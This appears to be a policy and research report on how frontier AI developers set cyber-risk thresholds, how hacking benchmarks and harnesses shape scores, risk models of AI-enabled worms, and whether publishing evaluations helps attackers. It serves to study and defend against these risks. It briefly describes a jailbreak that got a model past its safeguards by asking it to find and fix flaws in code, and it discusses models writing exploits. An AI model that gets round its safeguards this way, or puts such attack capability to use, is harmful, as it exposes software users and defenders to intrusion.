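| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High | It automates a complete attack on a reasonably hardened target |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Tier 2 of 3 | The wording is nearly the same as for High |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Probably over the line | "Extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" were one of the examples given |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber placement under the thresholds listed above | They concern weapons, sabotage and automated research |
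| Google DeepMind | Unclear | The results don't show how much harm to expect |
| Meta | Cyber 1, but not Cyber 2 | It takes over a well-protected network, assuming that it does so cheaply or quickly |
| Amazon | Below the line | It does not discover new flaws |
| xAI, 2025 | Nowhere | There was no cyber threshold |

The OpenAI placement is uncertain because a model can also reach Critical by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, which doesn't strictly require a zero-day. If the deception was original enough, OpenAI might decide it couldn't rule Critical out. The company says in its legal framework that it has treated thresholds as crossed in such cases, even without direct evidence.

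Changing the test network would affect the model's classification more than changing its score. Meta's Cyber 1 would no longer apply if the attack began inside the network, the machines had old unfixed flaws and no one was watching for intruders, even if the model succeeded in all ten attempts. OpenAI would also have a weaker case for High. Two companies with identical thresholds could therefore still disagree because one had built an easier test network.

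### How much the industry agrees on

On 13 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus around two dangers: models that greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can run an entire attack by themselves. It also found that nearly every company treated the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

The point about zero-days is the best supported. Of the six companies whose thresholds the Forum lists, all but Google DeepMind mention newly discovered flaws, but they give them different weight. Amazon requires them for its threshold to be met, Anthropic and Microsoft include them as one of several examples, and OpenAI treats them as one of two ways to reach its Critical level.

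The companies agree much less about beginners. In the Forum's table, only Microsoft refers to low-skilled attackers. Amazon's attacker is "moderately skilled", and the other four companies don't specify a level of skill. Only OpenAI and Meta describe fully automated attacks, while Anthropic's older wording covered models that "enhance or automate" attacks. The companies' agreement on what to worry about is useful, but they have not agreed on where to set the threshold. The table was also soon out of date, because eleven days later Anthropic replaced the policy quoted in it.

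The Forum acknowledges that developers have not settled what "significant" uplift means, what counts as "state of the art" security, or how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that the frameworks generally neglect highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

For evidence, the Forum recommends combining several tests and looking at particular bottlenecks, namely whether a model can do much better than existing tools at planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, extending its access inside a system, or attacking a hardened target alone. These are sensible questions, but the companies don't share a set of tests for answering them. No benchmark in the Forum's partial list of public benchmarks is listed for all six companies. The only one listed for all three of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind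 is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix ordinary software problems.

Developers have a good reason to avoid using exact scores as thresholds. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that success on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A company with a threshold of 50 per cent on that test would have crossed it within three months, perhaps without its models becoming much more dangerous in practice. General wording lasts longer, but it leaves more to the company's judgement when a release is due.

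### Putting probabilities on a threshold

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found no universally accepted cyber thresholds. They think companies can set more exact thresholds without depending on a single test. They criticise existing thresholds for relying on narrow evidence and for being too loosely connected to specific attack scenarios. They argue that a threshold should be a quantity with stated uncertainty, so that developers can tell when they are approaching it.

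They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each point represents something uncertain, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended company. An arrow from one point to another means the first affects the probability of the second. New evidence changes the probability of every point connected to it, according to the rules of probability. The same diagram can combine benchmarks, expert attacks and information about real criminals.

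A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Before testing the hypothetical model, its developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it can break into well-defended companies. A model with that ability would pass the range test 90 per cent of the time. A model without it would pass 30 per cent of the time, because the range is easier than a real network. The model passes, so the probability that it has the ability becomes

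(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 56 per cent.

Experts then use the model against a more realistic target and fail. The developer thinks this would happen 40 per cent of the time if the model had the ability and 90 per cent if it did not, so the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 36 per cent. If a criminal has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that the criminal gets a model that can do the job is 0.36 × 0.20, or about 7 per cent.

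Suppose the developer has promised to act if the result exceeds 5 per cent. It could improve its safeguards until only 10 per cent of criminals got past them, which would bring the result down to just under 4 per cent. If someone later published a reliable way around the safeguards, the result would rise again and the developer would have to respond, even though the model had not changed. Under OpenAI's present system, the model's rating would stay at High throughout, and only the separate judgement about safeguards would change.

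A developer using this method would have to write down how much each test should change its risk estimate, preferably before seeing the results. It couldn't just say that it had considered all the evidence. It would also have to choose a tolerable level of risk and keep updating the estimate after release.

Many of the probabilities would be guesses. The example also treats the two tests as separate pieces of evidence. If the same poor harness held the model back in both, the developer would count one problem twice unless it added the harness to the diagram. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge important limitations and don't propose a definitive threshold. They demonstrate the method on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. AI can affect how convincing the messages are, how well they suit each victim and how many an attacker can send, but it can also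 help defenders block them.

Guesses matter most when a result is close to the threshold. Suppose a second developer accepts everything in the example except that it thinks a model without the ability would pass the range 60 per cent of the time, instead of 30. Its final estimate is 4.4 per cent, so it would release the model that the first developer would hold back. But the two companies would at least know what they disagreed about, and could investigate it by running weaker models through the range and counting how many passed.

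## Why do experts draw different conclusions from the same test results?

The two hypothetical developers who ran the same range test disagreed only about how often a model without the ability would pass anyway. In real disputes over cyber evaluations, experts have to estimate what a model with a given score could do against real targets, and then how much harm people would cause with that ability. They can fully accept a test result and still disagree about either estimate. Because the uncertainties multiply, small differences in each estimate can become a very large difference in expected harm.

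### From a score to an ability

A model's score depends on the test conditions, which the testers choose. ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, shows how much the harness can matter. Each task gives the model a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that fixed it. A program then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes.

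*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Anthropic's models and their competitors. Every model got the same harness, 300 turns and six attempts at each of 41 flaws. In half of the attempts, the harness also urged the model to continue if it stopped early. With this harness, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 flaws, and no other model reached it on any. One competitor reached it on two flaws when it ran in a proprietary harness, so testers who used only the shared harness would have concluded that it couldn't reach that level.

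Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. As in the payroll example, repeated attempts can raise the success rate a great deal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks with different rules. Many average over single attempts, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. Either rule could be right, depending on the attacker. One who practises on a copy of the victim's software can fail fifteen times and still succeed, but one on a monitored network may get only one try.

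Results also depend on what counts as a success. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched flaws, gives a model two hours to turn each one into a working exploit. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw on 157 tasks, or broke into the target on 226 if successes with a different flaw also count. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, managed 15 and 36. The newer model therefore succeeded about ten times as often under the stricter rule and about six times as often under the looser one. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's builders estimate only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws permit such an exploit, so the 157 successes are 17 per cent of all the tasks but about 27 per cent of the feasible ones. The count of 226 is better for judging danger, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

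ExploitGym's main results also come from software with some standard protections switched off, and UK AISI's ranges in April had no active defenders. Both conditions make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. Limiting the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model can use makes it look less dangerous. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out, so a reader who worries about patient attackers may think a score understates the danger, while one who trusts corporate defences may think the same score overstates it.

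Failures are just as open to interpretation. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that imitates industrial control systems. AISI warned that the failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. A month later, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10, twice as often as before.

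### The public tests have run out

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July 2026 that a large share of cyber benchmarks were saturated. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless".

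Slater sells an alternative to such tests, but Anthropic ran into the same problem. Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Epoch AI found that the model had essentially saturated two widely used benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym. A benchmark can stop being useful before any model scores 100 per cent, because some tasks contain mistakes. For instance, about 5 per cent of the software flaws in CyberGym have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw.

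Some of the replacements are harder versions of the old tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both require a working exploit, while earlier benchmarks often accepted proof that a flaw existed. The new tests may soon become too easy as well. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months after Cheng and colleagues published their results.

Other replacements, such as CyScenarioBench, test longer operations. Irregular builds the benchmark by studying real incidents and turning them into attack trees, diagrams of the routes open to an attacker and what each step requires. It then creates new networks around these trees and keeps the networks private. In one scenario, the model must find a password in a recording of a meeting. Scores were still well below the maximum in June, when Epoch AI listed 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, 36.7 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5,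 and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Irregular tests whole operations because, it says, models often do well at separate tasks but fail to combine them, for example when they can't recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk. But the failures it describes suggest that such tests overestimate the risk from a model working alone, because they miss those failures and so make the model look more capable than it is. They could still underestimate the risk from a model working with a person who fixes its mistakes.

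### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected companies access so that they could secure important software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* summarises the main claims, which were that the model had, without human help, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and combined several flaws into longer attacks. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, report that Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

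Reactions to Mythos varied widely. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advised policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who objected that outsiders couldn't test the model and that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about the model, answered his critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put himself at "50/50" on that question.

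Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that some critics had been discussing an early version of Mythos Preview. Testers had run certain benchmarks on that version, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing members received in April was much stronger, but several of the benchmarks used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the gap barely showed.

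Epoch AI then combined the benchmarks, including the newer and harder ones, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of these benchmarks measure exploit writing, and even the low end of the range for Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend. This is good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, although the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

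The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no unsaturated benchmark measured that ability. Epoch AI found that the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

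Two other pieces of evidence suggest, but don't prove, that earlier models were already good at this. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But several AI scanners had already checked curl, so there may have been little left to find.

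Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and rated their severity more accurately. This still saves a lot of work, because a person has to check each report. If the main advance is in writing exploits, the most urgent danger for defenders may come from flaws that are already public. Halstead and Righetti report that in one of Anthropic's tests, the model wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. A company that takes a month to install patches would be exposed for almost all of that time.

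### From an ability to the harm it causes

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, ran a survey to estimate how much damage a given ability would cause. They told all respondents to assume the same test result, which removed any disagreement about what the model could do.

They studied worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, and in particular worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017 and caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage by the study's estimates. Both used exploits that the NSA had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Attackers launched both worms within about two months of the leak, which suggests that developing the exploits had been the hard part.

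The study calls such code an "elite exploit". It must work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely, give them at least an administrator's control, and affect more than 10 million systems. The browser attack that helped GPT-6 Astra earn OpenAI's Critical rating would probably not qualify, because the victim normally has to open a web page.

The study assumed a test result in which AI enables 25 per cent of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. It also assumed that the model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it.

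The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, it multiplies the probability that the class is capable of launching such a worm by the probability that at least one member is willing, which gives the chance of an attack, pᵢ. It then combines the classes and multiplies by the damage, D:

expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × D

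Multiplying the chances that each class of attacker does not attack avoids double-counting years in which more than one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two classes matter. Lone hackers have a 20 per cent chance of being capable and a 50 per cent chance of being willing, so their chance of attacking is 10 per cent. States have a 90 per cent chance of being capable and a 5 per cent chance of being willing, so theirs is 4.5 per cent. The chance of at least one attack is about 14 per cent, and if a worm causes $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1.4 billion. If AI raises the lone hackers' chance of being capable to 80 per cent, the expected damage rises to about $4.3 billion, even though nobody has become more willing to attack.

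Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people, some of them cybersecurity experts and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first round in July and August 2025, and thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered the second that winter. Respondents estimated the capability and willingness of each class. In the first round they also estimated the overall risk directly, and their median answers were as follows. The first row is calculated from the increases the study reports.

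| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with the assumed AI ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the assumed AI ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The experts' estimates of how much the risk would rise are more believable than their estimates of total damage. Since 2009, only two worms of this kind have caused $1 billion or more in damage, an average of roughly $1 billion a year. The respondents' starting figures are at least ten times that, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. They put more weight on their other estimates, including the risk model's estimate that the AI ability would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the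 first major worm alone. The sample was tiny, some of the experts had commented on drafts of the study, and nobody will ever check most of these forecasts against what happens. Still, the direct estimates consistently put the increase in risk at about two- to fivefold.

The risk model's damage figure, by contrast, came from the authors alone. They used a range of $1 billion to $150 billion for the respondents' estimates, with little evidence to support it. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch", which stopped it after seven hours. Simple extrapolations of the damage if it had spread for another 2 to 13 hours range from $6 billion to $3 trillion. Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figures unrealistic, and took their upper limit from scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's.

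Respondents also disagreed about who would attack, especially how willing states would be and how capable the organised groups between lone hackers and states were. This matters for policy even when the totals agree. If lone hackers are the main danger, a model that refuses dangerous requests could prevent much of the harm, but a capable state could find a way around the refusals or steal the model.

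The survey compared three release policies. Under the first, anyone could download the model, with no safeguards. Under the second, the developer would keep the model on its own servers, train it to refuse dangerous requests and protect it against attempts to trick it. Under the third, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers would get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought the second and third policies would each reduce the risk compared with the first, but respondents differed widely on how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws, and some thought the eventual open release would cancel most of the benefit.

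The survey also shows how quickly such estimates go out of date. In its summary, the median forecast for when AI would reach the assumed ability is 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, though the main text gives 2032 and 2030. After Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti thought these forecasts looked conservative. They could not rule out that an equally capable model, openly available and without safeguards, would already have the assumed ability. The closest exploit they knew of gave complete control of computers running FreeBSD, an operating system they estimated had far fewer than 10 million users. Expert teams with very large budgets had obtained that exploit, so it doesn't show what a moderately skilled person could do alone.

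### Nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, in an attempt to connect benchmark scores directly to losses in dollars. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting in, gaining more control and moving to other machines.

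The researchers needed estimates of how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to make these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The scenario involved ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

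Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the rest the researchers used simulated experts, copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as five different specialists. To check this method, the researchers compared the simulated and human answers on the ransomware scenario. On probabilities, the two differed by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. On quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by as much as 70 per cent. Once the factors were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

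The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. But the pattern still matters, because a test of the model can't measure those quantities. Better scores might narrow the experts' disagreement about the chance of success but not about how many people would try.

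In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Oddly, it lowered the risk for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by leading states. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the original data, which lowered the averages, so the method may account for part of the drop. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

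Saturation is a problem here as well. The researchers measured ability with Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. When they ran their final simulations in October 2025, the best model they considered solved 55 per cent of Cybench. Six months later, Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it. Once a benchmark is saturated, the method can't distinguish stronger models on it, so they all get the same Cybench-based risk.

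### One score and two expected losses

An illustration with invented figures shows how far reasonable people can diverge. A model takes over the payroll range in four of ten attempts. Two analysts accept the result, and they agree that without the model, 200 criminal groups would each attack ten companies a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cause $2 million in damage per success. They estimate the effect of the model as follows:

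expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success

| | Without the model | Analyst A, with the model | Analyst B, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 220 | 600 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Expected loss per year | $80 million | $158 million | $5.76 billion |
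| Loss added by the model | | $78 million | $5.68 billion |

Analyst A notes that nobody was defending the range and expects real security staff to stop most attacks. A also thinks criminal groups are short of people to negotiate ransoms and launder money, a shortage that a hacking model doesn't fix. Analyst B expects newcomers to join in, automation to triple the number of attempts, and attackers to move on to richer victims.

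Analysts A and B differ by less than a factor of three on every input, but B's total is 36 times A's, and B's estimate of the added loss is 72 times A's. If a government would tolerate up to $1 billion a year in added losses, A would approve the release and B would block it.

Now suppose both see a test on a well-defended range and conclude that the real success rate is 5 per cent. A's total rises to $264 million and B's falls to $3.6 billion. The gap narrows from 36-fold to about 14-fold, but they still disagree about the release.

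B's method also has a flaw that no range test would reveal. It assumes that the 400 newcomers succeed as often as the established groups and attack equally rich victims. If the newcomers succeed only 2 per cent of the time and cause $1 million in damage per success, B's original estimate falls from $5.76 billion to $2.16 billion. Anyone who multiplies averages this way should first check whether the extra attackers resemble the existing ones.

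### What better tests could settle

Better tests could remove much of the disagreement about ability. Evaluators could publish scores at several budgets, for both single and repeated attempts, so readers could pick the conditions that fit the attacker they have in mind. They could give a new model and its predecessor the same budget and the same unexamined software to find out whether the new one is better at finding flaws. Ranges with active defenders would show how much a model's success depends on nobody watching. A trial with moderately skilled people could test the ability that Halstead and Righetti assumed, though it would take each participant months.

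None of this would show how many people want to release a worm. The best evidence on that is historical. Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Many were apparently carried out by individuals or small groups before 2005, when security was weaker. Only four of the 17 damaged data. This record is good evidence that some people will cause widespread disruption when it is easy, but weaker evidence that they would destroy data on purpose.

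Facts about today's attackers are even harder to get. As Murray and colleagues point out, criminals rarely disclose their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and nobody can report an attack they didn't notice. Police forces, insurers and intelligence agencies are better placed than AI evaluators to fill these gaps. Software companies could help establish how quickly customers install patches. Halstead and Righetti guess that 90 per cent of users of common software install them within two weeks to three months, but they found no good recent data across different products.

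Some questions can be answered only after the event. A first major worm might frighten companies into improving their security, or it might inspire imitators, so Halstead and Righetti modelled only the first worm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical predictions at least make it possible to learn from what happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something in the model needs correcting. Working out what to correct would also require knowing how many attacks had been attempted, since damage could stay low because few people tried or because defenders had improved just as fast.

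## Does publishing an evaluation help attackers more than defenders?

Evaluators could settle some of these disagreements by publishing more about their tests, but attackers can read whatever they publish. How much that matters depends on what they release. In the payroll test, the developer could publish any of the following:

- The score, such as four successes in ten attempts. Buyers and regulators learn how capable the model is. An attacker learns which model to use, but could find that out by trying several.
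- The task set, meaning the imitation network and its rules. Other evaluators can then run the same test on other models. An attacker gets somewhere to practise, but practice networks and hacking puzzles are already easy to find. The bigger cost is that future models may train on the solutions.
- The harness, which is useful both for checking the score and for attacking real companies.
- The full record of an attack, with every command the model typed and every reply it got. This shows whether the model really broke in or found a shortcut that the testers had left by mistake. It is also a worked lesson in breaking into a network.
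- A working exploit, if the model wrote one for real software. The software's maker can use it to test a repair, and an attacker can use it on anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

### The case for openness

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue for publishing harnesses. They decided to publish their own, which makes several small AI models cooperate to attack other models and search for flaws. They planned to let anyone download the harness, the attack strategies and the scores, but to share the harmful text the attacks produced only with researchers who ask for it.

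Riegler and colleagues argue that outsiders need to run their own tests, because a developer's score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If outsiders have to ask the developer for the tools, their scrutiny depends on the company they are scrutinising. The researchers think this would be worst for regulators, defenders with little money, and organisations deciding which model to buy.

A dispute in June 2026 shows why common tools would help. The US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Riegler and colleagues point out that there was no shared way to measure how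 much ability the jailbreak added. The government lifted the restriction within three weeks, after CAISI had tested the safeguards. A public harness would have given both sides the same baseline, although they could still have disagreed about how much extra ability was too much.

Many security specialists also worry about relying on the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts between late April and mid-July 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a main finding was that the government can't verify AI companies' claims. The experts also feared that the government's dependence on the industry's expertise could let companies capture their regulators.

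Defenders have another reason to want published tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors, where reliability is essential. Attackers can use an unreliable tool and try again when it fails.

Supporters of openness also doubt that secrecy keeps much from the most dangerous attackers. Riegler and colleagues say that a skilled reader could rebuild their harness from the paper alone. They also cite AgentFlow, which automatically searches for better harnesses. AgentFlow used a model that anyone can download to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. The search took a week on a cluster of 192 processors, which a government or a rich criminal group could afford. Withholding a harness would still delay attackers somewhat,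 but Riegler and colleagues reply that defenders also need the tools soon.

### The case for restraint

Most attackers are less capable than a government, and Riegler and colleagues accept that lack of expertise is a real barrier for the typical attacker. In one of their experiments, their full harness, built around a small model, found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the handcrafted parts of the harness, the same model couldn't trigger any of them. The researchers had tuned the harness to those nine flaws, so it might do much worse on real software. But the skill was clearly in the harness, whose handcrafted parts took months of expert work. Because the researchers published it, anyone can download it and use that work without repeating it.

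Harnesses also matter for stronger models. In the AgentFlow research, the same model passed from about 20 to about 80 per cent of a set of general computing tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it used.

Publishing evaluations would worry people less if defenders fixed flaws quickly. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured how long repairs take using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers. Before April 2026, a group of mostly very large technology firms fixed only 28 per cent of the flaws in the sample within 90 days of the report. Their customers then had to install the repairs. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy a fix, and note that many older systems never get one.

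AI may make those neglected systems more attractive to attackers. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that writing an exploit used to take so much skilled labour that attackers concentrated on popular software or valuable victims. An AI agent can cheaply try thousands of obscure systems and make a profit even if most attempts fail. Small suppliers with barely maintained software would then face attacks that were not previously worth the effort.

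Zhuo and colleagues believe capable attackers will build such agents whatever anyone publishes, so they want defenders to build them too. They still oppose giving the agents away, and would confine them to audited cyber ranges and pass on what they learn through other agents that can only defend. They also call for better benchmarks covering every stage of an attack.

### What makes a publication dangerous

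The AI field had a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students rebuilt a version of the model and published it to show that the delay was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

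Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought people were relying on this comparison without checking whether it fitted. They proposed a set of factors for judging whether a publication increases or reduces misuse. (They left out the other benefits of open research, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which might outweigh a loss of security.)

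How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand it, and how much else they need before they can use it. The same factors apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to get everyone to adopt it.

Attackers might get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or sharing it with one another. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher used it, the field would end up publishing everything. They tell researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to decide. By this standard, Riegler and colleagues can argue that criminals could rebuild their harness, but not that a rival laboratory would have released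 one.

A publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what is published. A new idea mostly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and almost anyone can use some ready-made exploits. Shevlane and Dafoe weren't writing about cyber evaluations, but their reasoning implies that whether publishing one helps attackers more than defenders depends on which material the evaluator releases.

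| Output | Attackers who gain most | Would they get it anyway? | Can defenders remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Anyone choosing a model | Yes, by trying the models | There is little to remove |
| Task set | Learners | Mostly, from existing puzzles and ranges | There is little to remove |
| Harness | People who can run it but couldn't build it | Expert groups would; many others wouldn't | Not with a single repair, because it works on many targets |
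| Full record | People who can follow and adapt a procedure | Experts would know most of it | Partly, by fixing the weaknesses it reveals |
| Exploit for an unrepaired flaw | Almost anyone with a suitable target | Only if they find the same flaw | Yes, once a repair exists and people install it |

### Why software customs may not fit

Shevlane and Dafoe think there is a good argument for disclosing ordinary software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. The maker can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to many users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw without the disclosure.

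These conditions don't always hold. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the locks, because many misuses of AI exploit people's habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no update stops people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI-generated material can help, but attackers can train their own systems to get past it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it.

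They wrote this before AI models could hack well, and cyber evaluations produce both kinds of knowledge. If a model finds a zero-day in a browser, that is an ordinary software flaw, and the usual practice of telling the maker first suits it because the maker gets time to remove the danger before the exploit is released. A harness isn't a flaw in anyone's product, so delaying its release helps only if defenders use the time to find and fix what it could exploit. By then the harness may also be more dangerous, because it can run a better model.

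### Evidence from software flaws

Mosk's study offers some evidence about what happens when firms disclose many more flaws. It compares 13 Project Glasswing firms, which had early access to Mythos Preview, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded, from six months before the April 2026 launch to six months after it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms increased their disclosures by about 120 per cent, or 36 more flaws per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29.

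The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, and the share they exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent. Earlier research that Mosk cites had given reason to expect worse, because it found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure.

The fall in the share is less impressive than it sounds, because the share halves if disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same. The share also fell mainly because attackers were already exploiting fewer of the flaws when they were disclosed, which suggests that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did. At the earlier rates, attackers would exploit only about five newly disclosed flaws a month across all 13 firms, so one or two more would be hard to distinguish from chance.

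Still, this is encouraging evidence for disclosing flaws in the usual way. It is much less informative about releasing harnesses, because the tool behind many of the disclosures stayed private. If anything, it supports publishing what a powerful tool finds while restricting the tool itself, although the study can't show what would have happened if everyone had had access to the model.

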